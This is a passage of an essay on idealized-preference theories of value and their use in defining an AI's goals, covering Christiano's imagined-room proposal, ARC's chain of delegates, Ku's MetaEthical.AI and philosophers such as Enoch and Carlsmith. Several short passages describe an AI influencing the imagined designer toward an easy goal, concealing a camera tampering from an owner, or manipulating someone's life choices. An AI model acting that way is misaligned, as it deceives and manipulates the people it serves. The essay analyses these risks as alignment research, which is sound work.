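"Simplest" here means having the lowest Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs some data. The simplest model of Ruth is therefore the shortest program that gives her recorded responses. A list of those responses would fit the record, but if the list were very long, a model of her mind would be shorter and, unlike the list, could also answer new questions.

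A third problematic program simulates the whole universe and locates the person in it. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, pointed out that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of someone's behaviour will consist mostly of that description. To use invented numbers, a model of Ruth's mind might take 10 trillion bits, because it has to include everything she has learned. The laws and starting state of the universe might take 10,000 bits, and directions for finding Ruth in it another 1,000. The universe program is far shorter and reproduces every recorded answer, but it doesn't isolate Ruth, so it can't show the designer what she would do in the imagined room, which she never enters in that universe.

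A similar problem arises if somebody is simulating Ruth. The shortest program might then describe the simulator, who could answer as Ruth until the record ends and in any way afterwards. Choosing a program only by its length and its fit to the record does not exclude this strange possibility.

Christiano was less worried about fragility, the possibility that a slightly wrong simulation of a brain would behave nothing like the person. He argued that fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a wrong model would soon make a prediction that conflicts with the record and could be ruled out. This is a good answer for situations like those in the record. But two models could make the same predictions about Ruth's first 22 years and different ones about her third century in the room, and no recording of her youth could show which was right.

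### What could go wrong in the room

The AI tries to get a high score, and Ruth decides how scoring works. Readers in 2012 asked whether the AI could get her to choose an easy goal. It can't send her a message, because she is imaginary. But before Ruth commits herself to a formula, she would be wise to simulate how the AI would respond to a draft. The simulated AI reasons just as the real one does, so it will follow whatever policy the real AI adopts. The real AI might therefore influence her choice by adopting a policy of behaving well only when the draft is easy to satisfy.

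One reader suggested sealing the room so that the calculation takes no input from the AI. That isn't enough, because Ruth has the computing power to build the AI inside the room. She could refuse to run it until she understands it thoroughly, which makes her caution the main safeguard.

The definition may also be too remote for the AI to use, as the computer engineer Wei Dai had pointed out at the time. An AI could become powerful by learning about factories and markets, but to pursue this goal it must also work out that a certain enormous calculation would behave like a woman called Ruth. Christiano had hoped that an AI as clever as we are could make that connection, since we can, and could learn about the calculation by watching people or asking them. By 2021 he thought it was unclear whether an AI capable of gaining power would manage this.

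He also came to see a more minor problem in relying on hypothetical people very unlike real ones. This problem looks at least as serious as the others if the result is meant to represent Ruth's values. Nobody has spent centuries alone with an all-powerful computer, and Rosati's complaint that an advisor is "not really her" would apply fully to whoever finally typed the formula.

Between the two versions, Christiano described another arrangement, called HCH. A man, Hugh, answers questions with the help of a machine. The machine answers as Hugh would if he had such a machine, so in effect he can consult copies of himself, who can consult further copies. Christiano thought this had plenty of problems but was the best available way to specify a person's enlightened judgement precisely. If each Hugh works for only an hour, no copy has time to change much, but the copies have to divide up questions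 that may need years of one person's thought.

### Delegating one day at a time

ARC's report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) is mainly about getting an AI to tell people what it knows. In its running example, an AI guarding a diamond may know that a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera, while the diamond's owner sees a picture that shows it still in place. In an appendix, ARC's researchers assume they have solved this problem for questions people can clearly understand, and ask how they could use the answers to give a powerful AI a goal.

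They can't just ask how good an action's consequences will be. Judging the far future may take concepts that nobody has yet, for example to decide whether some alien form of life matters morally. So they ask for smaller judgements. Applied to Ruth, the procedure is as follows:

1. The AI predicts several versions of Ruth tomorrow, one for each thing it might do today. If it orders groceries, she has dinner. If it doesn't, she misses a meal.
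2. Ruth compares these versions by what happens to them, and picks the one she would most like to decide for her. Call that person H₁.
3. The AI predicts whom H₁ would pick from the same possible futures, which gives H₂, and so on for a long time.
4. The AI chooses today's action by predicting how much the final delegate, H_limit, would like it.

By default, Ruth picks a near-future self, because she trusts people who are very like her. She can pick somebody else if she is about to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely, and she can also pick a machine. In a world with chance events, she chooses among probability distributions over delegates, and the researchers leave open how to combine the opinions of the possible delegates.

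This approach stays much closer to ordinary life than the room does. The delegates live in futures that the AI could bring about, and the AI protects them while they think. The AI does not have to predict their opinions in detail, because it can expect that they will want to be alive and have resources. It therefore keeps people safe, gains influence on their behalf and waits for them to work out what they want. The researchers assume that keeping people safe is compatible with gaining influence, that people are content for AI systems to wait, and that the people involved are basically reasonable.

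Small errors at each step could still add up. ARC's researchers accept this risk because people already take it. Everyone makes choices today that affect who they will be tomorrow, and can only hope that the changes lead somewhere good. The comparison is fair up to a point, but Ruth's friends can argue with her at 40 if they dislike what she is becoming, and nobody now acts on what she will think at 80. The researchers' argument is strongest if the AI waits before carrying out H_limit's predicted wishes.

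### An advertisement and some bad air

Someone can change Ruth's values without harming her in any way she would notice by tomorrow. In an example adapted from ARC, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips shows her a ten-second advertisement, and five years later she devotes her life to making paperclips. She can't find anything wrong with her reasoning, so asking her about it won't expose the manipulation.

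ARC's researchers suggest comparing Ruth with versions of herself who each saw a different advertisement. She has no strong preference about which advertisement she sees, so she would be equally happy to delegate to any of 100 such versions. If 99 of them think covering the world in paperclips is a bad idea, the AI can go by their opinion without understanding how the other version's advertisement works.

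The rule fails if good thinking depends on unusual conditions. Suppose people slowly go mad, without being able to tell, unless the air has almost exactly its normal composition. Perhaps 97 of 100 mixtures that seem equally harmless cause madness, so the average Ruth is mad. The researchers would therefore override the average in favor of situations that closely resemble the conditions humans are adapted to.

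A good argument can also be rare. Suppose the slaveholder of 1800 would keep his opinion in 99 of 100 futures and change it only in the one where he reads a former slave's memoir, and suppose he has no preference beforehand about which book he picks up. The rule then treats the memoir like the paperclip advertisement, and appealing to the conditions humans are adapted to doesn't obviously favour reading it. ARC's researchers call the method only their best guess and say that formalizing it would involve many complications.

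They also separate the person who judges a future from the people living in it, so the AI can't raise its score by making those people easy to please. The researchers acknowledge that the judge may then have different preferences from everyone in that future. A snapshot protects Bob from his assistant in the same way and has a similar drawback.

### Would she report her own mistake?

When Wei Dai asked what the new version was meant to improve, Christiano named two problems, remoteness and unfamiliar people. Wei Dai doubted that it fully solved either. An AI seeking power needs to predict likely futures, but a long chain of delegates might lead to someone in a very unlikely one. That person would also be busy with their own life. If the AI copied them into a virtual room to ask what Ruth should do today, the copy would know that the room wasn't the real world, a drawback the 2012 version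 also had.

Christiano replied that, ideally, the AI would ask each person only what they wanted for their own future. If it couldn't provide that, it would count the failure against the decisions that led to it and consider a different path. Nobody would have to judge their whole situation, or suspect that they were one of the people defining the AI's goal.

Christiano didn't think this would work in its strong form. People may become wiser and realise that something in their past was bad, but if they say so, the AI may choose a path on which they never exist. Suppose that Ruth, at 50, adores her two children but thinks the AI manipulated her into her marriage. Reporting this could help the Ruth of today, but it could also mean that the older Ruth and her children never exist, so she has a strong reason to say that all is well. Christiano added that many other ways of defining values share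 this problem.

In a later discussion, *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, a reader worried about people who want things they would rather not want, and about those who want to hurt others to get ahead. A researcher on the project replied that AI should give people time and safety and keep their options open while they decide how to reflect and what to value. The work wasn't meant to substitute for those decisions, and the researcher had never seen a proposal for replacing normal moral deliberation that "didn't seem really bad". On this view, Ruth herself revises her values, and a model of her is useful mainly for predicting what she needs in the meantime.

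### Ku's search for the rules behind the values

June Ku wants to include less of the person in the process than Christiano does, and to use more exact rules for finding the part that matters. Ku's project, MetaEthical.AI, defines an ethical goal in computer code. As *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* explains, the definition assumes unlimited computation and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it.

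The AI first looks for a decision algorithm in each brain, meaning a set of beliefs, preferences and rules for acting on them. The algorithm's structure has to match the brain's causal processes. The algorithm should also summarise the person's behaviour compactly and make the person as reasonable as the evidence allows, which philosophers call charity. Next, the AI works out what the beliefs and preferences are about. It starts with sensations and builds up from them using logic and causation, so a thought about an apple might be interpreted as a thought about whatever causes certain red and round sensations.

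Because the algorithm has to match Ruth's brain, a program that describes the whole universe doesn't qualify. Ku avoids one of the hazards in Christiano's first step this way, but has to assume that the designer already has a complete model of Ruth's brain, while Christiano's version needed only a record of what she did.

Even a complete model of a brain may not settle what its owner values. A questioner under Ku's *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* compared the brain to a thermostat, in which a metal strip bends as the room warms and works a switch. Nobody can tell whether the thermostat is meant to heat or cool the room without knowing whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku answered that people refer to outside things through the way they reason about the causes of their sensations, and that this reasoning is in the brain. The questioner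 then pointed out that a being able to predict every particle in someone's head would not need beliefs and wants to explain that person. Ku's claim that one reading of a brain explains it better than another therefore depends on somebody's standard of explanation.

### Ruth's standards for changing her mind

A *higher-order* utility function scores ways of valuing and deciding, whereas an ordinary one scores outcomes. For example, Ruth may think that she shouldn't form convictions when she is lonely and that she should treat similar cases the same way. These standards resemble Lewis's desires to desire, but they also cover how to reach a decision. Ku defines Ruth's *rational utility function* as the one her decision process would arrive at if it met such standards better, without unrelated distortions of her values.

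Ku first tried to extract the standards from the brain and apply them directly, but came to think that brains are too messy for this. Instead, the AI simulates many possible continuations of Ruth's thinking from the snapshot and combines the values they reach, somewhat as the parliament of Ruths did. A continuation counts for more if it satisfies her higher-order standards well and introduces little distortion. Ku calls the lack of distortion *agential identity*, by analogy with personal identity. It should ensure that the result shows Ruth's dispositions and not those of "a stranger or a funhouse mirror distortion".

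The following table is a much simplified illustration with invented scores from 0 to 1. The weight is the product of the two scores.

| How Ruth's thinking continues | Standards satisfied | Agential identity | Weight | Favours the convent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues it through with friends | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | No |
| Falls in love with a believer | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Lives in silence for thirty years | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | Yes |

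The convent loses by 0.72 to 0.38. But if the designer's test gave the thirty years of silence an agential identity of 0.8 instead of 0.2, that continuation would have a weight of 0.72, and the convent would win by 0.92 to 0.72. Ruth's brain and the simulated lives are the same in both cases, so the decision depends entirely on how much the designer's test treats silence as distorting a person.

One reader noticed that Ku's rule for combining values ranked outcomes without giving them numbers, so it couldn't determine whether a middling outcome was better than an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed, and planned to rank gambles as well as outcomes.

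The same reader objected that the result depends on how the designer divides outcomes. Suppose one continuation ranks the convent above trading and nursing, and another ranks it below both. If we measure disagreement by counting the pairs they order differently, they disagree about two pairs. If the designer lists a convent in Kent and a convent in Devon separately, they disagree about four, although neither continuation's preferences have changed. Ku's initial version assumed that the designer has a correct list.

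### Distortion by whose standard?

In the discussion of *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, a reader asked how to tell a distortion from a change that belongs to the person, since one person's bias may be another's taste. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in value that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order standards. Ku expects noise, biases and mere associations to count as distortions, but the definition doesn't list them.

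This deals well with the case of Greta, the blunt woman whose advisor needed more empathy than she had. If none of Greta's standards calls for empathy, adding it distorts her values, and the gentler advisor gets little weight. If she has always thought she should become more like her tactful grandmother, the same change can count as progress. The designer doesn't have to decide whether empathy is good in either case.

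Ku's definition is stricter about changes that a person has no rule for. Suppose a man becomes more patient while nursing his dying father. He never held that illness in the family should shape his values, and he didn't reason his way to patience. Ku's definition seems to count the change as a distortion, although the man may consider it the best thing that ever happened to his character. We could say that he had an unspoken standard of learning from such experiences, but if the AI may attribute unspoken standards that freely, it can make almost any change legitimate.

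The standards can change as well. Ku says that we can assess a standard only by appealing to others, and that a standard rejected this way is something like an outweighed reason, not a distortion. That works if Ruth's standards mostly support one another. But suppose that by some of her standards she should trust tradition over argument, that by others she should do the reverse, and that each set is acceptable by its own standards. The AI would then need a rule for which set to apply first, and Ruth's brain may not contain one.

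So the designer can tell distortion from legitimate change without an outside theory of what is good, as long as the person has standards that settle the case. But the designer still needs some prior standard. Ku's method relies on the person's standards at the snapshot and on the designer's idea of charity, which helps determine what the AI takes those standards to be. The reader also objected that much of what makes people individual lies in their distortions. Ku doesn't expect all possible agents, or even all humans, to share the same standards, and notes that a shared standard could still give different people different results by taking their present state into account.

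### People who want to stop changing

Wei Dai raised a harder case with Ku. People's moral views seem to depend heavily on their surroundings, especially the status games they play. Dai asked what the algorithm would do if those games made many people want to freeze their moral views against further reflection.

Ku replied that conscious desires don't matter much in the theory unless they are supported by the standards people implicitly appeal to when they reflect. Status games affect what people believe, but the AI would avoid that influence and follow correct reasoning.

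Suppose Martha belongs to a strict church and never wants anyone to argue her out of it. If she wants this because she would lose her friends, and her own standards condemn believing things to keep friends, Ku's AI would set the wish aside and let the simulated Martha reconsider. She might find that outrageous, but the AI would be applying her own standards. But if loyalty to her faith is her deepest standard for deciding what to value, satisfying her standards better means changing less. A frozen disposition would then give much the same answers as a frozen verdict, because refusing to revise is also a way of responding to arguments.

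The reply doesn't fully answer Wei Dai's other point, that people's basic standards may be too thin to determine their moral views. If so, removing the influence of status would leave several views that fit Martha's standards equally well, rather than revealing what she really thinks. The choice between them would then depend on the rule for combining continuations.

Ku thinks status games are a much bigger problem for Christiano's approach, which simulates the whole person, biases included. The simulated people might get wiser, but they might also stagnate, go subtly mad in their strange surroundings, or turn into people whose values no longer reflect the originals'. Ku would prefer to understand normative reasoning precisely and extrapolate only that. This is a strong criticism of Christiano's 2012 proposal, but MetaEthical.AI also simulates continuations of the whole brain, because Ku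 gave up on extracting the standards directly. It relies on the weights to remove the distortions this introduces.

### Side by side

The three designs differ on all four of the questions from the first section.

| | Room (2012) | Chain of delegates (2021) | MetaEthical.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is frozen | A model that fits recorded behaviour | At most, today's choice of a first delegate | A decision process and its higher-order standards |
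| What goes in | Whatever the person looks up | Predicted facts about possible future selves | Many possible inputs to a simulated brain |
| What comes out | A definition of utility | How much the last delegate likes an action | A weighted combination of values |
| When it stops | When the person decides to finish | After a long time | Perhaps when the standards call for no more change |

The last entry depends on Ku's unofficial guess that people's standards amount to some kind of reflective equilibrium, a state in which someone's principles and particular judgements fit together. If Ruth could reach several such states, the AI may not be able to determine from her standards which one to aim for.

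Wei Dai preferred Christiano's 2012 design to Ku's in one respect, because it assumes less about metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. Ruth can spend a century on that question before she types anything. Ku's AI has an answer programmed in, and if that answer is wrong, every result will rest on the mistake. Ku sympathises with this worry and proposes having the AI check whether the programmed theory matches what people mean by "ought", and ideally revise the theory if it doesn't. Ku is still unwilling to rely on a person in a room, because even the most virtuous people in history had moral flaws that are obvious in hindsight.

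Neither definition is close to something an engineer could run. Ku reports that automated tests cover about 42% of the procedures in the code, mostly the easier ones, because a program written for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test. The only part Ku knows to be uncomputable is Kolmogorov complexity, and a finite approximation could replace it. Ku expects a practical version to make its best guess from ordinary data about people instead of complete models of their brains. Its guesses about Ruth would be only as good as its ability to predict from such data how she would change her mind.

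## 2005 to 2021: What could justify one way of idealizing over another

Christiano gave Ruth centuries alone with a powerful computer, while Ku proposed weighing many continuations of her thinking by her own standards for changing her mind. The two procedures could easily produce different answers about the convent. A designer needs a reason to pick one over the other, and the philosopher David Enoch has argued that most full-information theorists can't offer a good one.

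### Why repair a watch?

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) compares informing a person's desires to repairing a watch. It makes sense for someone who wants to know the time to change the battery or clean the mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, so that it was four o'clock whenever the hands pointed to four, the watch could never be wrong and repairing it would be pointless.

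If informed desires only track what is good for a person, a designer has the same reason to inform them as to change the battery in a measuring device, which is to make them more accurate. But many full-information theorists hold that informed desires ground a person's good. On their view, the convent is good for Ruth *because* she would want it if informed. Enoch asks why anyone should improve desires first if desires make things good. He thinks these theorists should start from people's actual desires, since they wanted to connect a person's good with the person as she is. But then the glass of bleach would be good for the thirsty person who asks for it.

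Theorists could reply that informed desires give more plausible results. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but points out that many other possible theories would give the same results, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Lewis had appealed to our ordinary practice of trying to imagine something more fully when we are unsure whether to value it. Enoch answers that people do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that the value is already there and that a better look will reveal it, so the practice supports idealizing as a way of tracking existing value.

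Enoch concedes that his arguments do little damage to a revisionary account of value. Such an account says that ordinary thinking about value is partly confused, and offers a replacement that keeps as much of it as possible. Sobel notes that this concession weakens Enoch's conclusion considerably, because Brandt, Railton and Lewis all offered their theories in roughly that spirit.

Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, defends the revisionary answer. Jurjako holds that a person's reasons depend on how they would respond if rational, and compares reasons with colours. Research on vision has led some philosophers to think that being green depends partly on creatures with colour vision, even though grass seems to be green whether or not anyone sees it. People who accept this dependence can still correctly call grass green. Attila Tanyi objects that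 we lose little by revising our view of colours, whereas reasons might lose their authority if they depended on us. Jurjako thinks they would keep enough of it, because people can still reason well or badly. Jurjako also doubts that a revision is needed, since surveys don't clearly show that ordinary people believe in values independent of anyone's responses.

According to Jurjako, idealization mainly serves to separate apparent reasons from real ones. This explains why a theory needs some idealization, but it doesn't help much in choosing which kind. A procedure that gave everyone a passion for seasickness would also separate what Bob wants today from what is good for him under the theory.

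### Wanting the thing itself

Sobel gives a more specific answer, arguing that an uninformed desire is, in a sense, for the option as the person falsely imagines it, and that information makes it a desire for the option as it is. For example, a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they would make each other miserable, wants a different marriage from the one she would get.

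The fair ice cream tasting has the same purpose. As with the watch, its organisers have an independent fact to get right, but that fact is about what each flavour tastes like, not about value. Which flavour is best for someone can still depend entirely on which one they prefer.

Sobel also answers the suspicion that theorists choose idealized desires to rig the results. He argues that nobody knows much about what a fully informed person would want, so anyone who wanted to rig a theory would surely choose a condition with more predictable effects. Enoch did not accept the defence and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

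Sobel's answer does seem to justify giving people information about their options. It also gives a designer a rule for choosing inputs, which is to include whatever helps the recorded person grasp what an option would be like. Under this rule, the designer could show Ruth a recording of an ordinary day in the convent, but not a stirring speech about the nobility of religious life, unless she would hear such speeches there.

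But the rule is of limited use. The taster already wants a flavour she will enjoy, and tasting helps her find it. Ruth has to decide how much a life of prayer should count against seeing her brother, and she can't settle that just by having an accurate impression of both lives. The rule also doesn't justify making the simulated Ruth calmer, kinder or more consistent than the actual one, so a designer who adds those traits needs a different argument.

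Kauppinen, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, offers a justification that, unlike Sobel's, also covers moral and aesthetic value. People who act on their immediate reactions often end up with results they themselves consider bad. They fall ill, damage their marriages, live among neighbours who distrust them and put up garish wallpaper. They learn to discount the reactions that cause such trouble and to rely on others. They can therefore treat some points of view as better than others without assuming that the better ones reveal an independent truth.

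Different problems call for different ways of idealizing. People need the view of an informed, impartial observer to get along with each other, that of an experienced critic to avoid boredom, and that of a well-informed advisor to look after themselves in the long run. Kauppinen imagines a pop star, Lady Giga, whom the critic admires for her inventive clothes but who loses the impartial observer's admiration because of how she treats her assistants.

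A designer could apply this by choosing the idealization to fit the question. If Ruth has often regretted decisions she made when exhausted, the system has a reason to simulate her as rested when she asks about a job. If she asks whether to report a colleague for theft, it has a reason to correct for her friendship with him. But a system can also stop someone having trouble by her own standards by changing those standards. Alice ended up eating badly and content because her assistant soothed her. So the designer has to count troubles by the standards in the snapshot, even though those standards may be part of the trouble.

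### Filtering wants or adding new ones

According to the philosopher Dorsey, both critics and defenders have missed that idealization can play different roles in a theory. It can determine whether the attitudes that count are those of the actual person or of an informed version of that person, or it can help explain what it is for the actual person to value something.

Dorsey idealizes only for the second purpose. He holds that something is good for Ruth only if she values it now, as she actually is. But whether she values it depends on whether she would still favour it after accurately considering what it might be like, with her attitudes made minimally coherent.

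Suppose a student wants to become a philosopher but has a mistaken idea of the job. If he understood it, he would lose interest and want to be a political activist instead, though activism has never appealed to him. Sobel's view implies that activism would be good for him. On Dorsey's view, neither career would be good for him, because his wish to be a philosopher wouldn't survive accurate information and he doesn't now want to be an activist.

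A template designer who follows Sobel runs U on the snapshot and acts on whatever the informed person wants, including things the person has never thought of. One who follows Dorsey uses U as a filter, which can remove some of the person's present wants but can't add any. The filter would stop a system from pursuing aims that mean nothing to the person, which is a considerable advantage if the system is powerful. But Sobel mentions someone who has no desire for pineapple and would love it after one taste. The filter leaves that person without pineapple unless the designer counts it under a more general desire for pleasant food.

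One critic thinks both views discount the student's enthusiasm too readily. Part of the good of learning about wine, for instance, is being wrong about it. People enjoy a bottle, grow out of it and surprise themselves by liking another. A system that immediately chose the wines Ruth would prefer as an expert would spare her the disappointments, but it would also take away most of the fun.

Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, argues for a simpler theory that relies on actual desires. The test case is Bernard Williams's example of a customer who orders a gin and tonic and unknowingly receives petrol. As Jurjako summarises the argument, the customer's desire for gin already explains why he shouldn't drink the petrol, since it won't satisfy that desire. Long deliberation might only do harm. If he dwelt on the possibility of dishonest waiters,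 he could become too frightened to drink in a bar again, and it is hard to see why that fear should determine what he has reason to do tonight.

Jurjako replies that asking what is advisable for the customer, given facts he doesn't have, is already a mild form of idealization. Whether or not this counts as idealization, a designer would freeze the person's ends and look up the facts, as in the bleach example.

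### If the designer only wants an indicator

The designer of an AI system can avoid much of this dispute by using a simulated Ruth only as evidence about what is good for her. Such a designer can fully accept Enoch's point about the watch, since they improve the simulation to make it more accurate, just as they would change a watch's battery. They can use any input that improves the evidence, whether or not it conveys what an option is like. They may also leave out true information that predictably distorts her judgement.

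But a watchmaker can check a watch against other clocks, whereas a designer who says that informed desires are a good indicator still has to say what they indicate. If they indicate Ruth's later satisfaction, the system has a reason to change her so that she will be satisfied. If they indicate health, friendship and knowledge, the designer could consult evidence about those directly, and Ruth's informed desires would be only one source among several. Railton's answer, that they indicate facts about the actual person and her circumstances, avoids both results, but it doesn't specify which of those facts make something good for her. Unless the designer can say what informed desires indicate, nobody can tell whether a change to the procedure makes them a better or worse indicator.

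### A self the size of a galaxy

In a 2021 essay, Joe Carlsmith examined the view that what someone should value depends on what an idealized version of them would value. He had regarded this view as his best guess about the nature of value but had come to doubt that it could provide an authoritative standard.

Carlsmith contrasts people with an imaginary robot that has a slot in its program containing the words "maximize paperclips". Engineers could make the robot far more intelligent and then look in the slot to check that its goal was still the same. He assumes that people have no such slot, only a tangle of desires, habits, beliefs and ways of thinking that the idealization is supposed to turn into definite values. On this view, the procedure's output determines what the person's true values are, so nobody can check the procedure by asking whether it preserved them.

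The idealized person may be very strange. Carlsmith thinks that a being able to hold full information would be more like a god, though philosophers often write as if someone could acquire it and remain recognisably human. He imagines Galaxy Joe, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in intricate patterns. The patterns probably aren't conscious, and Galaxy Joe can't explain their appeal in terms the present Joe understands, beyond saying that it is a little like happiness.

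The present Joe could create that world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. He can see what is good about the puppies, but Galaxy Joe warns him that choosing them would be a terrible mistake. If the theory is right and Galaxy Joe is the right idealization of Joe, then he can't be wrong about what is valuable for Joe. But the procedure that produced him may have gone wrong, in which case his opinion carries no more weight than the robot's.

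Rosati objected that such an advisor might have no authority over the person. Carlsmith argues that calling the advisor "fully informed" doesn't settle whether it has that authority.

### Insight or mind-hacking

The same doubt arises with much smaller changes. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too has to decide whether her idealized self should read it. Before reading it, she would probably call its effect brainwashing, but afterwards she would call it an insight into how to live.

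Or suppose people who spend time in machines that produce bliss come to regard it as the highest good, because the experience sends such strong reward signals to the brain. Travel, good food and love also work partly through reward signals. Somebody who now cares more about friendship and achievement might call the machine addictive, while its users might say she doesn't know what she is missing.

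One possible test is whether the method of persuasion would have worked for any message. If a speaker could convince Bob of anything, or a flashing pattern could make him want anything, his agreement is no evidence about the merits of what he came to want. This test catches some of the worst cases, but it also counts against attachments that few people would give up, since someone who loves their home town would probably have loved another one if they had grown up there. And the egoist novel would pass the test if it persuades people because of its ideas about egoism.

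Because the theory makes the truth about a person's values depend on the idealization, the novel can't be judged by first settling whether egoism is right. Something else has to distinguish a good procedure from a bad one. Carlsmith considers three possible sources for that standard: something independent of the person's attitudes, the attitudes the person actually has, or the attitudes they would have once idealized.

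### A procedure that depends on nobody's attitudes

Full information seems the most promising candidate for a neutral standard, because a person who has it can't make mistakes about means or decide anything out of ignorance.

Carlsmith doubts that this is enough. An ant, too, could in some sense become a being with a galaxy-sized brain and full information, but it would be odd to consult that being about what the ant should value. People don't decide whether to put down a sick dog by asking what a godlike descendant of the dog would say. If humans are different, defenders of the theory have to explain why. They must also decide what to do about someone who cares little for the truth and would choose to stay comfortably deceived, because giving this person full information imposes a value that the person doesn't share.

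The order in which a person learns the facts is also a problem, as it was for Ines. Theorists who rely on full information often accept Hume's view that no one can work out from facts alone what to want for its own sake. If Hume is right, a person who knows every fact still has to decide what to do about conflicts between their values, with no more guidance than before.

Theorists therefore add conditions, such as reflective equilibrium between principles and particular judgements. But somebody has to decide how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition. Scientists can justify a preference for simple theories if simple theories tend to be true. Without an independent truth about value, that justification doesn't apply to values. The advice to reflect in a cool hour has the same problem. It is sensible, but the facts don't show that a person's real values are the ones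 they have when calm rather than when angry or in love.

### Freezing a person's rules for reflection

The alternative is to let each person choose how they are idealized. If Ruth trusts calm thought more than anger, her idealized self should be calm. Yudkowsky's phrase "more the people we wished we were" reflects this approach, and Ku develops it in detail using higher-order standards.

Letting Ruth's own views about how to reflect decide the method keeps the designer's preferences out, but she may not have a settled view. She may trust argument on Monday and experience on Friday. She can't resolve this by using the best method of reflection, because she is unsure which method is best. Carlsmith also asks why her views about how to reflect should outrank everything else she cares about. If she hates a colleague and wishes she didn't, both are desires, and the fact that one is about the other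 doesn't explain why it should take priority.

For a designer, his most important objection is that this approach makes people's views about reflection infallible. Those views determine the procedure for evaluating all their other attitudes, but are never evaluated themselves.

Suppose the snapshot of Ruth at 22 includes the rule that a conviction is really hers only if she would reach it without anyone's influence. Following this rule faithfully, the system simulates her thinking in isolation for years. She gradually stops caring about her brother, since much of her affection for him depends on seeing him. The system reports that her love for him was not authentic and plans accordingly.

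The living Ruth would probably reject this at once, and she would be right to count it against her rule. People often test a method by its results. Someone who has always tried to judge by simple principles may give up on a principle when following it would mean doing something monstrous. Ruth can likewise treat her love for her brother as evidence that solitary reflection is a bad guide. The frozen record doesn't allow this, because it uses the rule to correct her love and has no way to revise the rule in response.

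Freezing a mistaken view of what counts as correction is therefore more serious than freezing an ordinary mistaken verdict. A later fact can correct the frozen belief that a glass contains water, but a mistaken view of correction distorts how every later fact is judged. The record then looks like a disposition to respond to anything new, but it contains a frozen verdict where it has the most influence, in the standard for judging new facts.

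A designer could reduce the risk by showing the simulated Ruth where her rule leads before applying it. The system would describe the isolated years, the loss of feeling for her brother and the resulting advice, then ask whether she still accepts the rule. She could then object on the basis of her other values. But if she revises the rule, the designer needs to know whether the revision is an improvement. Ruth's present standards can't settle that unless the designer again treats them as infallible. One might answer that she should use the standards she would have if she were wiser.

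### Why self-endorsement is too cheap

The third option is that the right procedure is the one a person would choose if they were idealized. This is circular unless someone has already specified how to idealize them. A theorist can try to make the circularity harmless by looking for a procedure that anyone would approve of after going through it.

Let P(s₀) be the person who results from applying procedure P to the snapshot s₀. P passes the test if P(s₀) endorses P. The invented example below applies three procedures to Bob as he was before he saw any conspiracy videos.

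| Procedure | Does he then endorse the videos? | The retreat? | The statistics course? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of conspiracy videos | Yes | No | No |
| A year at a religious retreat | No | Yes | No |
| A year-long statistics course | No | No | Yes |

Each procedure passes its own test and fails the tests set by the others. The same problem arises beyond this example, because a procedure that convinces Bob some goal is supremely important will also leave him grateful for the procedure and wanting anyone like him to go through it. If a procedure turned him into a paperclip maximizer, he would approve of it because it led to more paperclips. Sufficiently effective brainwashing would likewise make him approve of having been brainwashed.

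Failing the test isn't decisive either. Someone who learns the value of peace by fighting in a war may be right about peace and still not recommend war as a way to learn it.

We could also require the person to endorse the procedure before it begins. This would rule out the videos, because Bob would not endorse them before watching them. But it would also make his actual attitudes the final standard for judging the procedure, which was the fault of the second approach.

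Adding more supervision doesn't help either. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself who think for a thousand years, while ten more check every step. He then asks why there aren't a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another team to check the checkers. Practical limits could justify stopping at ten copies if the procedure only estimated the person's values, but it is supposed to *define* them. If the choice of ten is arbitrary, there is no reason to accept the resulting answer over the one that eleven copies would have reached.

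### Hoping for agreement

The choice of procedure would matter less if everyone who reflected for long enough, in any sensible way, reached the same conclusions. Carlsmith allows that this may happen. When Wei Dai pressed him on it in the discussion of the essay, Carlsmith called it an empirical question and guessed that people's conclusions would depend a fair amount on where they started.

A designer could run several procedures on one snapshot and look for agreement. But somebody has to choose the procedures. Including the conspiracy videos will spoil the agreement, and excluding them assumes an answer to the question of which procedures are legitimate. The versions could also agree for a bad reason. Carlsmith raises the possibility of an idea so infectious that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever precautions they take. Their agreement would then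 look to a designer like the best possible evidence, even though the infectious idea had caused it.

Partial agreement among the idealized versions of Carlsmith is more realistic. Hardly any plausible version would want to torture cats or spend his life eating bricks. If so, Carlsmith can treat those as mistakes without knowing which version is authoritative. He might also prefer a world designed by any of these versions to one he designed himself without further thought. This seems right, and a system could use such agreement to rule out many options. But it wouldn't settle the choice between the puppies and the mirrored machines, where the versions differ and the stakes may be enormous.

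A reader commented on the essay that idealization works best in small steps. People who are fending off disasters or competing could let versions of themselves without those pressures decide on the next step. Carlsmith agreed that this would often be better than relying on his present self. The reader added that the method soon loses its value, because once the most obvious problems are gone, the remaining steps raise the hard questions again. Even an easy step can change the balance between someone's conflicting desires. If the system removes Ruth's money worries before she reflects, her ambition may weaken relative to her wish for quiet.

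### Deciding whom to trust

Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has authority over a person unless the person gives it authority. There are facts about what he would value under various conditions, but he still has to decide how to respond to them. One of his friends was distressed by the thought that the friend's own idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replies that the friend could refuse to follow that self, even if every idealization procedure led to the same result.

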